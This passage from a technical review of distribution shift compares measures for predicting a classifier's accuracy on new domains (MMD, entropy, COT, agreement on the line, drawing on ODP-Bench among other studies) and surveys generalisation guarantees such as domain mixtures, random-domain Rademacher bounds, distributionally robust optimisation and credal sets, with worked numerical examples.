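The theory was also poor at ranking the networks by target error. With the HΔH-divergence, the full bound had a rank correlation with target error of about 0.5. Without λ, which requires target labels to compute, the correlation fell to about 0.15. Source error alone had a correlation of 0.71, so adding the divergence made the ranking much worse, presumably because the bound weights both terms equally and the divergence varied between networks for reasons that had little to do with error.

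Vedantam and colleagues then looked for measures with no such theory behind them. Entropy is a measure of how spread out a network's predicted probabilities are:

entropy = −Σ p log p, with the sum over the possible labels,

averaged over the target inputs. It is low when the network is confident. Fisher alignment compares which of a network's parameters most affect its output on source inputs and on target inputs. The Jacobian norm measures how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with target error, first alone and then in a weighted sum with source error. One version of the sum has the same weights for every environment, and the other has weights fitted to each environment separately.

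| Measure | Alone | With source error, same weights everywhere | With source error, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.712 | – | – |
| Entropy on the target | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.812 |
| Fisher alignment | 0.441 | 0.092 | 0.727 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.420 | 0.762 | 0.834 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.283 | 0.560 | 0.829 |
| MMD, means and covariances | 0.100 | 0.733 | 0.808 |
| HΔH-divergence | 0.154 | 0.336 | 0.772 |

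The paper's abstract names Fisher information, predictive entropy and MMD as good predictors. The evidence is strongest for entropy, which on average did at least as well as source error in every column. Its results were less consistent across individual datasets. It did better than source error on rotated digits (0.853 against 0.744) but worse on VLCS (0.557 against 0.625) and PACS (0.662 against 0.732). The evidence for Fisher alignment is weaker, since adding it to source error raised the correlation only from 0.712 to 0.727, even with separate weights.

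Entropy is another measure of confidence, so in both studies confidence predicted accuracy better than the distances did. Their results for MMD seem to conflict, since Guillory and colleagues list it among the distances that fail and Vedantam and colleagues list it among the successes.

### Why two studies disagree about MMD

The good results for MMD all come from combining it with source error, and the best of them, 0.829, also requires separate weights for each environment. Vedantam and colleagues fitted those weights to the measured target errors of 70% of the networks, then predicted the errors of the rest. The results show that networks with a larger MMD tend to do worse in a given environment than their source error suggests. But fitting the weights requires labelled target data, so a hospital couldn't use this method to predict accuracy if it had only unlabelled images.

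With the same weights everywhere, adding the Gaussian MMD to source error lowered the correlation from 0.712 to 0.560. Similarly, Guillory and colleagues found that a line relating MMD to accuracy loss on corruptions no longer fitted when applied to natural images. In both studies, MMD gives some information about accuracy loss, but the number of points lost per unit of MMD varies with the kind of shift.

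The studies also computed MMD differently. Guillory and colleagues compared only the average features of the two domains, which is MMD with a linear kernel, so they could miss differences that a Gaussian kernel would detect. This difference probably matters less than the fitting, because in the other study the version based on means and covariances did nearly as well as the Gaussian version when the weights were separate, and better when the weights were the same everywhere.

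### Ten predictors on 29 data sets

Both studies covered only a few kinds of shift. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods of predicting accuracy on 29 target data sets, using 1,444 trained models. For each data set, they tested how well each method ranked the models by computing the rank correlation between its scores and the models' true accuracy.

None of the ten methods measures the distance between source inputs and target inputs, as Fréchet distance and MMD do. The closest is confidence optimal transport (COT), which uses a Wasserstein distance to compare the model's predicted labels on the target with the known labels of held-out source data. Each prediction is a list of class probabilities, and each label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The distance is the smallest average change that turns one collection of lists into the other,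 and a large distance counts as a sign of low accuracy.

The table gives results for COT and three other methods. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a confidence threshold on source data and predicts target accuracy as the share of target inputs with confidence above that threshold. The agreement method estimates accuracy from how often different models give the same answer.

| Target data set | COT | Difference of confidences | ATC | Agreement |
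|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corrupted photographs) | 0.980 | 0.884 | 0.951 | 0.991 |
| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 0.844 | 0.742 | 0.970 | 0.932 |
| PACS (new styles) | 0.498 | 0.657 | 0.708 | 0.909 |
| iWildCam (new camera traps) | 0.190 | 0.341 | 0.669 | 0.508 |
| TerraIncognita (new camera traps) | −0.122 | 0.282 | 0.370 | 0.422 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours at a new hospital) | 0.796 | −0.506 | 0.296 | −0.637 |
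| Waterbirds (waterbirds on land) | −0.960 | 0.825 | 0.219 | 0.473 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays of ill women) | −0.786 | −0.752 | 0.052 | −0.530 |

Nine of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7 on CIFAR-10-C, but none did on either set of camera-trap photographs. Earlier papers had tested mostly on corruptions, which partly explains their optimistic conclusions. Natural shifts vary a lot, and NICO++ turned out to be easy. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because its background changes mostly alter the inputs without changing the labelling rule.

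The difference of confidences, which did best in the earlier study, passed 0.7 on only five of the 29 data sets. The two studies used it for different purposes. As Yu and colleagues describe it, their score is the change in confidence, with no term for the model's initial accuracy. Suppose a weak model's accuracy and confidence both fall from 60% to 55%, and a strong model's both fall from 90% to 75%. The change in confidence predicts both losses perfectly, but ranking the models by it puts the weak one first, even though the strong one is still more accurate. Networks can also be overconfident to different degrees, which Guillory's team allowed for by fitting a line for each network.

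### Why a ranking can come out backwards

COT ranked the models almost exactly in reverse order on Waterbirds, with a correlation of −0.960. Random guessing would give a correlation of about zero, so the reversal must be systematic.

The task in Waterbirds is to classify the bird in a picture as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training data, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. The target contains only waterbirds on land, the group that models classify least accurately, so every image has the same correct label. COT fails here because it compares the predictions with labels from the source, where both kinds of bird occur.

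Suppose a quarter of the source images show waterbirds, and every model is fully confident in its answers. If a model labels a fraction a of the target images as waterbirds, its accuracy is a, and its COT distance is |a − 0.25|.

| Share called waterbirds, which is also the accuracy | COT distance | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.15 | 60% |
| 60% | 0.35 | 40% |
| 80% | 0.55 | 20% |

The better the model, the further its answers are from the mix of labels in the source, so COT ranks the models backwards. The same can happen on CheXpert and on CelebA, where COT's correlation was −0.922, because each target again contains a single label. Models predict illness on CheXpert, where the target is ill women, and blond hair on CelebA, where the target is blond men.

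Methods that treat high confidence as a sign of accuracy have a different problem, because they can rank a worse network above a better one. For example, a network that relies on the background might classify a waterbird on land as a landbird with 95% confidence. A better network that uses both the bird and the background might classify it correctly, but with only 60% confidence because the two conflict. Yu and colleagues offer this kind of explanation for CelebA, where ERM models tend to classify blond men as not blond with high confidence because nearly all the blond people in the training data are women.

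They also checked whether targets with a single label are enough to cause the failure. They split PACS by category, so that a target might contain only dogs, and tested five methods that don't need a mix of labels. The average correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across the seven categories. So a single label doesn't by itself cause those five methods to fail, which suggests that the spurious correlation is the cause. COT was not one of the five, and the single label is enough to explain its failure.

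Confident mistakes don't always reverse the ranking. The difference of confidences scored 0.825 on Waterbirds, its second-best result on any target without synthetic corruptions, behind one of the ImageNet sets. COT's ranking is sometimes backwards, but reversing it every time wouldn't work, because COT was the best of the ten methods on the tumour data, at 0.796. Someone with only unlabelled images couldn't tell whether to use the ranking or its reverse without knowing something about the labels.

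### Results from 2026

In *TABMF*, Kamel, Atienza and colleagues (2026) built a model that turns a whole table of labelled data into a single list of numbers, called an embedding. They started from models pretrained to make predictions from tables, then trained them further so that two random samples of the same table get similar embeddings and different tables get different ones.

They then took nine prediction tasks from TableShift, a benchmark of shifts in tabular data. For each task, they measured the distance between the embeddings of the source and target test data and compared it with the average accuracy loss published in earlier research for a range of models. The rank correlation was 0.933 for one version of their model and 0.917 for the other. One of the pretrained models reached 0.850 without the extra training, and a set of standard summary statistics reached 0.733.

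Nine tasks are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. A standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.933 over nine points at roughly 0.7 to 0.99. Swapping two neighbouring tasks in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation by 0.017, which is the whole difference between the two versions. Kamel and colleagues decline to treat the order of the methods as evidence that one is better than another.

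The embedding also includes the labels, which may well be why the distance works. In the tabular data that Liu and colleagues studied, changes in the labelling rule accounted for most of the larger accuracy losses, and a distance on the inputs alone can miss such changes. But computing this distance requires labelled target data, so the result doesn't help someone who has none. It is still evidence that a distance which includes the labels can explain accuracy losses across tasks.

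*CURE-OOD* provides evidence for the opposite conclusion. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that use CT scans to predict four outcomes for patients with head and neck cancer, such as death or the spread of the cancer. They divided the scans of 2,366 patients by four scanner settings, such as exposure time and slice thickness, and trained a separate model for each combination of setting and outcome. This gave 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar test sets, with 100 patients in each set.

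They measured accuracy with the C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks correctly by risk. Guessing gives about 0.5. The C-index fell in all 16 cases, by 0.001 to 0.299. They measured how detectable each shift was with the AUROC, the chance that a random patient from the unfamiliar set gets a higher "unfamiliarity" score than a random patient from the familiar set. An AUROC of 0.5 means the score doesn't separate the two sets. Their own unfamiliarity score adds up how far a patient's predicted risk exceeds the average in the training data.

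The rank correlation between how detectable a shift was and how much it reduced the C-index was 0.05. For example, the change in exposure time was equally detectable for the model of local recurrence and the model of distant spread, with an AUROC of 0.646 for both, but the C-index fell by 0.05 for local recurrence and by 0.30 for distant spread.

This is suggestive, but noise may partly explain why the correlation is weak. In one of the four tasks, only 134 of the 2,366 patients had the outcome, or about six in a test set of 100, and a C-index based on six cases is very imprecise. The detection scores also covered a narrow range, from 0.52 to 0.65, which makes a correlation with the losses harder to detect.

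A distance can even be smaller for the target than for new data from the source. Tran (*Decodable but Not Accessible*, 2026) audited 13 versions of a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. The source was ISIC 2018 and the target was PAD-UFES-20, both public collections. Tran measured how far each image's features were from the nearest class average in the training data, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the features vary in each direction.

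In all 13 versions, the typical target image was closer to the training data than the typical source test image was. In one group of versions, the median squared distance was 8.6 for target images and 13.5 for source test images. The AUROC was about 0.40, so a score based on this distance would flag source images as unfamiliar more often than target images.

The training method caused at least some of this. The networks had learned from unlabelled target images through domain-adversarial training, which is designed to make the two domains hard to tell apart. About 62% to 64% of target images were also nearest to the average for moles, the most common class in the source, compared with 53% of source test images. The domains still differed enough that simple classifiers trained on the same features could distinguish images from the two collections, with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.81.

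Two ways of measuring distance on the same features gave conflicting results. The target images were closer to the nearest class average than the source's own test images were, yet a domain classifier could clearly tell the two collections apart. Tran tested whether distances can identify target images, not whether they predict lost accuracy. Still, a hospital that relied on the first distance would have had no warning that its images came from somewhere new.

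### Predicting accuracy without a distance

The simplest alternative is to look at source accuracy. When researchers plot target accuracy against source accuracy for many models, the points often fall close to a straight line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Where it holds, the model that is best on the source is also best on the target, so researchers can choose it without measuring a distance. The correlation of 0.71 for source error among the 12,000 networks fits this pattern, although Vedantam and colleagues stress that networks with the same source accuracy still varied a lot on the target.

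Knowing that a line exists doesn't reveal where it runs, and finding out seems to require target labels. Agreement on the line is a way around this. It relies on the observation that the rate at which two models agree often follows the same line as accuracy, and measuring agreement takes no labels. The method has three steps:

1. For each pair of models in a collection, measure how often they give the same answer on source inputs and on target inputs.
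2. Fit a line that predicts target agreement from source agreement.
3. Apply the same line to a model's source accuracy to predict its target accuracy.

Suppose three pairs of models agree on 90%, 80% and 70% of source inputs, and on 75%, 60% and 45% of target inputs. Each point of agreement lost on the source corresponds to 1.5 points lost on the target. A model with 85% source accuracy should then have 67.5% target accuracy.

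In *ODP-Bench*, agreement had a correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 data sets, more than any of the other three methods in the table above. ATC did so on 19 and COT on seven. But agreement requires a collection of models, whereas confidence requires only one.

Its exceptions include some of the cases where reliable prediction matters most. Its correlation was −0.637 on the tumour data and −0.530 on the chest X-rays. Accuracy on the line also fails on the tumour data, where networks with equal accuracy at the training hospitals differed widely in accuracy at the new one. It fitted Liu's tabular data much less well when the labelling rule had changed.

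In the colour-and-shape example, classifiers' agreement rates on the source and target can lie exactly on a line that predicts target accuracy wrongly. This happens in a collection of classifiers that each follow colour on some randomly chosen images and shape on the rest, in varying proportions. Colour and shape agree on 67.5% of source images and 30% of target images, so for every pair of classifiers in the collection, each percentage point of disagreement on the source corresponds to 70/32.5, or about 2.15, points on the target. If accuracy followed the same line, the colour classifier would be right on 68% of target images and the shape classifier on 46%, but the true figures are 10% and 75%.

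Confidence predicts the loss no better here. A network that uses both bits and gives the correct probabilities for the source has an average confidence of 85% on the source and 74% on the target, so the difference in confidence predicts an accuracy loss of 11 points. The actual loss is 75 points, because the network follows colour.

Yet 74% would be exactly right under covariate shift with the same mix of shapes and colours. Since the unlabelled images are the same for both targets, any method that uses only those images and the source data must predict the same accuracy for both.

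## What can be guaranteed for an unseen or partly known domain

In domain generalisation, nobody can measure the distance to the target during training, and no guarantee is possible without further assumptions. For any classifier, there could be a target with the same inputs as the source in which every label is the opposite of the classifier's prediction. The classifier would have 100% error on that target, and nothing in the source data rules such a target out.

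A guarantee therefore requires limiting which targets are possible. The limits researchers have tried range from allowing only mixtures of the sources to allowing any distribution within a given distance of them.

### Mixtures of the source domains

Suppose the target Q is a mixture of the source domains P₁, …, P_k, with unknown weights αᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1. Then, for any classifier h,

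R_Q(h) = Σ αᵢ R_{Pᵢ}(h)

≤ max over i of R_{Pᵢ}(h).

The first line holds because a share αᵢ of the target's examples comes from Pᵢ. The second holds because a weighted average can't exceed the largest number being averaged. So the target error is at most the worst source error, and the proof uses no distance, joint error λ or assumption about the kind of shift.

This is useful when only the proportions of known groups change. For example, on a website with any mix of the CivilComments groups, the ERM model's accuracy would be at least the 56% it reached on its worst group, apart from sampling error.

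In any mixture of the two colour-and-shape sources, colour matches the label between 80% and 90% of the time, so the colour classifier's error is at most 20%. This limit doesn't apply to the target, which isn't such a mixture because colour matches the label only 10% of the time there.

If we allow negative weights, a combination of the sources can match the target. Eight times the second source minus seven times the first gives a colour match of 8 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.9 = 0.1, and the same weights give the correct target errors of 90% for the colour classifier and 25% for the shape classifier. Even weights of −1 on the first source and 2 on the second would put the colour classifier's error at 30%, above the shape classifier's 25%. But this assumes that the difference between the two sources continues in the same direction, and we can't tell from the sources how far it continues.

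A new hospital with its own tissue stain, or a new camera trap with its own background, is not a mixture of the old ones. A guarantee for these cases needs an assumption that allows new domains to fall outside the mixtures of old ones.

### Domains drawn at random

One such assumption is that every domain, including the target, is an independent random draw from a distribution over domains. The source domains then play the same role for unseen domains as training examples play for unseen examples. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, use this idea to bound a classifier's average error over all domains, L(h). With k source domains and m examples from each, and with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

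L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + 2ℛ_{mk} + 2ℛ_k + 3√[ln(2/δ)/(2mk)] + 3√[ln(2/δ)/(2k)].

L̂(h) is the average error on the training data. ℛ_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class of classifiers can fit random noise on n examples:

ℛ_n = E[sup over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)],

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The bound allows any difference between domains, including a change in the labelling rule.

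Two of the terms depend on the number of domains but not on the number of examples in each, so more data from the same hospitals can't reduce them. The last term alone is often too large to be useful. At 95% confidence, it is 2.56 for three source domains, a common number in image benchmarks, and 0.28 for the 243 source traps in the camera-trap data. Getting it below 0.1 takes almost 2,000 domains.

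Li and colleagues conclude that a model for new domains should be simpler than a model for familiar ones, because it can overfit to the domains as well as to the examples. They recommend choosing the complexity by leaving out one source domain at a time and testing on it, since testing on held-back examples from known domains overestimates how well a model will do on new ones. Leaving out a domain did worse than using held-back examples in DomainBed, but Li and colleagues argue that the testbed couldn't search the settings of deep networks finely enough. When they used linear models on fixed features, where complexity is easy to control, leaving out a domain worked better than using held-back examples.

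They also prove that ERM approaches the best classifier in its class as the number of domains grows, with the gap shrinking at a rate of 1/√(mk) + 1/√k for typical classes. They suggest that anyone who claims a method improves on ERM should either prove a faster rate or state the assumptions that let the method's classifiers extrapolate. This is reasonable, though we can infer little from a rate when there are only three domains.

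An average can also hide failures. For all but a share κ of unseen domains D, Li and colleagues show that

R_D(h) ≤ L(h) + √[V(1 − κ)/κ],

where V is the variance of the classifier's error across domains. V is unknown, but for errors between 0 and 1 it is at most L(h). If the average error is 1% and κ is 5%, the limit is 1% + √(0.01 × 19), or about 45%. Markov's inequality, which uses only the average, gives a better limit of 1%/5% = 20%. Once the average error reaches 5%, neither inequality rules out complete failure at one new hospital in 20.

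### How many domains are enough

Li and colleagues infer from their two bounds that a strategy that works well on average should also work well in the worst case, because the second bound rises with the first. But the errors themselves needn't rise together. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives a simple counterexample with two classifiers. One has 30% error on every domain. The other has no errors on half the domains and 50% error on the rest, so its average is 25%. ERM picks the second classifier, although it is no better than guessing on half the domains.

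Dwork and colleagues therefore aim instead to keep the error below a threshold τ on nearly every unseen domain. They assume that some classifier in the class has error below τ by a margin α on every domain, and make no other assumption about how the domains are related. Their method picks the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over the source domains, rather than the lowest average error.

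The number of domains it needs depends on the domain shattering dimension, d. A class of classifiers shatters a set of domains if, however one divides the set in two, some classifier has error below τ − α on every domain in one part and above τ on every domain in the other. The dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. With k source domains, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of unseen domains on which the chosen classifier's error exceeds τ is at most a constant times

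(d log²k + log(1/δ))/k.

A nearly matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better in general, although its proof slightly enlarges the family of domains and uses a stricter threshold.

In the colour-and-shape example, suppose that domains differ only in c, the share of inputs on which colour matches the label, and that τ = 0.30 and α = 0.04. The dimension d is then 2, although the two bits have 16 possible classifiers. Two domains with c = 0.1 and c = 0.9 can be shattered, because the colour classifier has low error only on the second, its opposite only on the first, the shape classifier on both, and the opposite of shape on neither. No three domains can be shattered, because each classifier's error is linear in c and so can't be low on the middle domain and high on the two outer ones.

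Now suppose 10% of all domains have reversed colours, with c = 0.1, and the rest resemble the two usual sources. A sample of 29 domains has a 95% chance of including at least one reversed domain, and one is enough for the worst-case method to choose shape. With one reversed domain among the 29, ERM would still choose colour, because colour matches the label about 82% of the time in the pooled data, more often than shape does. With only the two usual sources, both methods choose colour.

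Dwork and colleagues also prove that d is at most a constant times the VC dimension times log(1/α). Any class that is learnable on a single domain is therefore learnable across domains in their sense, given enough domains. d can be much smaller than this bound. For example, it is 1 if all the domains are similar under a modified H-divergence.

### Using the geometry of the domains

The results so far do not account for how far apart the possible domains are. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, include this distance by treating each domain as a point in Wasserstein space, where the points are distributions and the distance between them is the Wasserstein distance. They assume covariate shift, so the labelling rule is the same in every domain, and compare each domain's features with the average over all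 domains.

Let r(z) be the ratio of a domain's density at features z to the average domain's density, and let C be the largest average of r² for any possible target, taken over the average domain. C − 1 is then the largest chi-squared divergence from the average domain, which is an f-divergence with f(t) = (t − 1)². Solving their concentration inequality for the error term gives

2√[(C − 1) ln(2/δ)/(kK)],

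where k is again the number of source domains and K is a lower limit on the curvature of the feature space. The bound also has terms for the complexity of the class and for the number of examples.

If night scenes make up 1% of the average domain and 30% of the target, and the domains otherwise match, C − 1 is 8.5. If night scenes made up 10% of the average domain instead, C − 1 would be 0.44, and the same guarantee would need about a nineteenth as many source domains. This fits the earlier finding that sparse coverage raises the error. However, someone who hasn't seen the target doesn't know C.

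The role of curvature is less clear. Wang and colleagues trained networks whose features lie on spheres, where a smaller radius means higher curvature. On PACS, Office-Home and Digits-DG, higher curvature usually went with a smaller gap between target error and training error. Photographs were the exception on PACS, with a small gap at every curvature. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a lower target error, as CORAL's results on *WILDS* showed. Higher curvature doesn't by itself make a model better either, because halving every feature quadruples the curvature, but a classifier can undo the change by doubling its weights.

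In a second experiment, the gap usually shrank as the number of source domains rose from one to three, and then to six by adding artificial mixtures of styles. The sources weren't drawn at random, and adding domains also added training images, so the experiment supports the theory's predicted trend more than its formula.

Wang and colleagues restate Gouk and colleagues' 2024 version of Li's bound. In this version, the final term shrinks as the total number of examples grows, and no sampling term depends on the number of domains alone. The bound can't hold in general as restated. A single fixed classifier can't fit noise, so its complexity terms are zero. The bound would then imply that testing the classifier on enough patients at one hospital reveals its average error across all hospitals. The 2022 version avoids this problem.

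### A ball around the training distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, makes no assumption about how domains arise. It assumes that the target lies in an ambiguity set, usually all distributions within a distance ρ of the training distribution P̂, and trains for the worst of them:

h = the h that minimises max over Q in U_ρ(P̂) of R_Q(h),

where U_ρ(P̂) is the ball of radius ρ around P̂. If the target is in the ball, its risk is at most the value of the inner maximum.

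The choice of distance determines which shifts are covered. In the table, each ball is centred on the pooled source from the colour-and-shape example and is just large enough to contain the target. The Wasserstein balls keep the labels fixed and assign a distance to changing each bit of the input.

| Distance | Radius needed | Worst-case error, colour | Worst-case error, shape |
|---|---|---|---|
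| Total variation | 0.75 | 90% | 100% |
| Kullback-Leibler, target from source | 1.40 | 90% | 100% |
| Wasserstein, either bit costs 1 | 0.75 | 90% | 100% |
| Wasserstein, colour costs 0.1 and shape costs 1 | 0.075 | 90% | 32.5% |

In the first three rows, robust training chooses colour, even though the ball contains the target on which colour fails. With total variation, this happens because moving a share ρ of the probability can turn at most a share ρ of right answers into wrong ones. A classifier's worst-case error is therefore its source error plus ρ, up to 100%, so classifiers are ranked as in ERM at every radius below that cap. For right-or-wrong loss, a ball in any f-divergence has this problem, because the worst case depends on the classifier only through its source error. Smoother losses can lead to different choices, because the worst distribution then gives extra weight to the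 examples with the highest losses.

The last row favours shape because changes in colour add little to its distance. Choosing such a distance requires knowing that colour is unreliable, information that ERM lacked.

The radius is just as hard to choose. If it is too small, the ball leaves out the target, and if it is too large, every classifier has a worst-case error near 100%. Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Credal Learning*, add that the worst distributions in a ball are often noise that no real source of data would produce, so training a model to handle them reduces its accuracy without any practical benefit.

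Critics also object to aiming at the worst case at all. Suppose model A has an error of 5% at 99 hospitals and 30% at one more, while model B has an error of 25% at all 100. Training for the worst case favours B, although A's average error is only 5.25%. One reply is that some uses can't tolerate a failure anywhere, so a much higher average error may be acceptable. That depends on how much harm a mistake does, so it can't be decided from the data.

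Another response is to take the worst case over a short list of real groups or domains instead of over the ball. By the mixture argument, a classifier's worst error over all mixtures of the listed domains equals its worst error on any one of them, so training only has to consider those domains. The method that raised the lowest group accuracy on CivilComments works this way. This approach avoids impossible data but protects only against mixtures of the listed groups or domains.

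### Credal sets

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that represents partial knowledge, without specifying which member is the true one or how likely each is. The mixtures of the source domains form a credal set, and so does a total variation ball. The lower and upper probabilities of an event are its smallest and largest probabilities under any distribution in the set. For the mixtures of the two colour-and-shape sources, the event that colour matches the label has a lower probability of 0.8 and an upper probability of 0.9.

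One could instead put a probability distribution over the members, as in the results on random domains. Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) object in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, following the philosopher and statistician Peter Walley, that this brings back the assumption of a single known kind of data. The objection makes sense for average error, because the average of a classifier's risks over many domains equals its risk in one domain that mixes them all. It has less force against Dwork's goal, since the share of domains with error above a threshold isn't an average of risks.

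Without a distribution over the members of the set, one classifier is clearly better than another only if its error is at least as low under every member and lower under some. By this standard, the colour classifier is better than the shape classifier on the mixtures of the two sources. If we add the target to the set, neither is clearly better, and someone has to decide how cautious to be.

Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Learning Theory*, describe several ways to build a credal set from a collection of training sets. One is to fit a distribution Lᵢ to each training set and allow for contamination, which means that a share ε of the data could come from anywhere:

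P = (1 − ε)Lᵢ + εQ, for any distribution Q.

The credal set contains all such distributions and their mixtures. With 10% contamination of the two colour-and-shape sources, the colour classifier's error lies between 9% and 28%. The set includes the target only if the contamination level ε is at least 87.5%. At that level, the upper limit on error is 90% for the colour classifier and 91% for the shape classifier, so colour still has a slightly lower worst-case error even with this very cautious set.

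Another method sets each outcome's lower probability to its smallest non-zero frequency in any training set. In one of the paper's examples, the first training set contains three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and the second contains six 5s and two 6s, so the lower probabilities are 1/3 for a 4, 1/3 for a 5 and 1/4 for a 6. Caprio and colleagues ignore zero frequencies so as not to discard evidence that 4s occur. But every distribution in the resulting credal set must then give 4 a probability of at least 1/3, and the second training set has no 4s. The credal set therefore excludes the observed frequencies of one of the two samples used to build it, which is a bad sign if the aim is to cover new domains.

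Given a credal set that contains the true distribution P, Caprio and colleagues prove bounds for a classifier ĥ trained by ERM on n examples from P. If the class is finite and contains a perfect classifier, the standard bound on ĥ's error is

(log|H| + log(1/δ))/n,

where |H| is the number of classifiers. The credal version counts only those that make mistakes under at least one extreme point of the set (a member that isn't a mixture of others). The improvement is modest, because only the logarithm of the count matters. With 100 examples, halving the count lowers the bound by about 0.7 percentage points.

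These bounds need training data from P itself, so they don't apply directly to an unseen target. A corollary extends them to any other member Q by adding the diameter of the set, which is the largest total variation distance between two members:

R_Q(ĥ) − R_P(h*) ≤ ε* + diameter,

where h* is the best classifier for P and ε* is the error due to limited data. This holds because no classifier's error can differ between two distributions by more than their total variation distance. A set that contains both colour-and-shape sources and the target has a diameter of at least 0.8, since colour matches the label 90% of the time in one source and 10% in the target. The guarantee is then very weak.

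The guarantee also depends on the target distribution being in the set. Caprio and colleagues mention statistical tests of that assumption but leave a guarantee that it holds to later work, and they check their bounds only on synthetic data. A user with no data from the target can't run such a test before relying on the model.

### Separating changes in inputs from disagreements between labellers

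A diameter of 0.3 could mean that the inputs vary, that the labellers disagree, or both. These causes have different remedies, so Venkatesh and colleagues build the credal set from two lists. One contains possible input distributions, such as the patients of different hospitals, and the other contains possible labelling rules, such as those of different doctors. Each pairing of an input distribution with a labelling rule is a possible domain, and the credal set contains all mixtures of these domains.

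Let η_X be the largest total variation distance between two input distributions. Let η_Y be the largest expected disagreement between two labellers under any one of the input distributions, and let η̄_Y be their largest disagreement on any single input. Then

max{η_X, η_Y} ≤ diameter ≤ η_X + min{η_Y, (1 − η_X)η̄_Y}.

In the colour-and-shape example, pairing the source and target inputs with the source and target rules gives η_X = 0.375, η_Y = 0.67 and η̄_Y = 0.69, so the diameter must lie between 0.67 and 0.81. Its actual value is 0.75.

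The two sources of uncertainty interact, because a disagreement about labels matters only for inputs that occur. Suppose two moderators disagree about every satirical comment but no others. They seem almost interchangeable on a forum where 2% of comments are satire, but disagree on 40% of comments on a forum where 40% are. Venkatesh and colleagues call this gating. In a simulation, they moved two input distributions along a line while keeping them about 0.38 apart. The distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels rose sharply when the inputs reached the region where the two labellers disagreed.

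If the inputs don't change, the diameter is the largest disagreement between any two labellers, which one can measure without knowing who is right. With ten labellers who follow fixed rules, about 375 examples labelled by all of them are enough to estimate it to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. If the labellers are inconsistent, counting disagreements overstates the diameter, so the estimate is cautious. For example, two people who each make independent mistakes on a random 10% of yes-or-no questions disagree on 18% of them, although they follow the same probabilistic rule and the distance between them is zero.

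Venkatesh and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any learner's excess error is at least half the diameter, however much training data it has. For the two annotators who disagree on 20% of sentences, every classifier disagrees with one of them on at least 10% of sentences. Venkatesh and colleagues also cite evidence that disagreement of 40% or more is common on ambiguous examples in tasks such as judging whether one sentence implies another. More data from the same annotators wouldn't reduce this disagreement.

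To train on such a set, one minimises the worst risk over the pairings, since mixtures can't be worse. A smoother alternative is to minimise

τ log Σ exp(R̂ᵢⱼ(h)/τ),

where R̂ᵢⱼ(h) is the training loss for input distribution i and labeller j. Here τ is a smoothing setting. As it approaches zero, training concentrates on the worst pairing, and as it grows, training treats the pairings more equally.

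Someone still has to choose the two lists, and this choice has the same effect as a radius, although the paper presents the method as robust training with no radius to tune. Some of the pairings may also never occur. If the lists include the target inputs and the target rule, the shape classifier's worst error is 51.8%, which occurs when source inputs are paired with the target rule. Its error in both real domains is 25%. The colour classifier's worst error is 90%, so the method would still prefer shape here. The experiments used only synthetic data, with 20 input distributions and 10 labellers giving 40,000 pairs of possible domains. The theoretical limits on the distance held for every pair, but when both inputs and labellers changed, the upper limit was too high by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

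### Leaving the degree of caution to the user

The people who train a model often don't know how it will be used. Singh and colleagues give the example of an engineer who trains a diagnostic model on data from European hospitals, without knowing where doctors will use it or how much risk they will accept. They propose that the engineer shouldn't choose between average and worst-case error at all. The model takes a number λ as an extra input, and the doctor sets it when using the model. (This λ has nothing to do with the joint error.)

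The number refers to conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. At level λ, it is the average error over the worst 1 − λ share of the source domains, so λ = 0 gives the ordinary average and λ = 1 gives the error on the worst domain. For model A above, it is 5.25% at λ = 0, 7.5% at λ = 0.9 and 30% at λ = 1. For model B, it is 25% at every level. B does better than A only when the average covers less than the worst 1.25% of hospitals, so intermediate values of λ allow much milder caution than worst-case training.

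One network now has to do well at every λ. Singh and colleagues train it with a method they call imprecise risk optimisation, or IRO:

1. Consider a way Q of spreading weight over the values of λ, and draw several values from it.
2. For each value, run the network with that λ as input, measure its loss on every source domain, and combine the losses at that level of caution.
3. Compute the gradient of each combined loss, and search for the Q that makes the average gradient as short as possible.
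4. Draw new values of λ from that Q, and take a small step down the average gradient.
5. Repeat until the average gradient is close to zero.

The shortest weighted average of the gradients gives a direction that helps at every λ, unless that average is zero. Suppose the gradients for two levels of caution are (3, 0) and (−1, 1). Their plain average is (1, 0.5), and a small step against it lowers the first loss but raises the second. Weights of about 0.29 and 0.71 give the shortest average, (0.18, 0.71), and a small step against it lowers both losses equally. If the shortest average is zero, no direction improves every level.

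In theory, the trained model's excess loss at the user's chosen λ shrinks with the square root of both the number of examples per domain and the number of values of λ drawn in training. This guarantee covers the source domains, combined at the user's level of caution, but not a target outside their range.

The first experiment used an artificial regression problem with 250 training and 250 test domains. The relation between input and output was positive in about half the domains and negative in the rest. Singh and colleagues scored each model by its maximum regret, the most its combined loss exceeded an ideal model's at any λ. The maximum regret was 0.87 for IRO, 2.01 for a model trained for the worst case and 6.18 for one trained for the average case.

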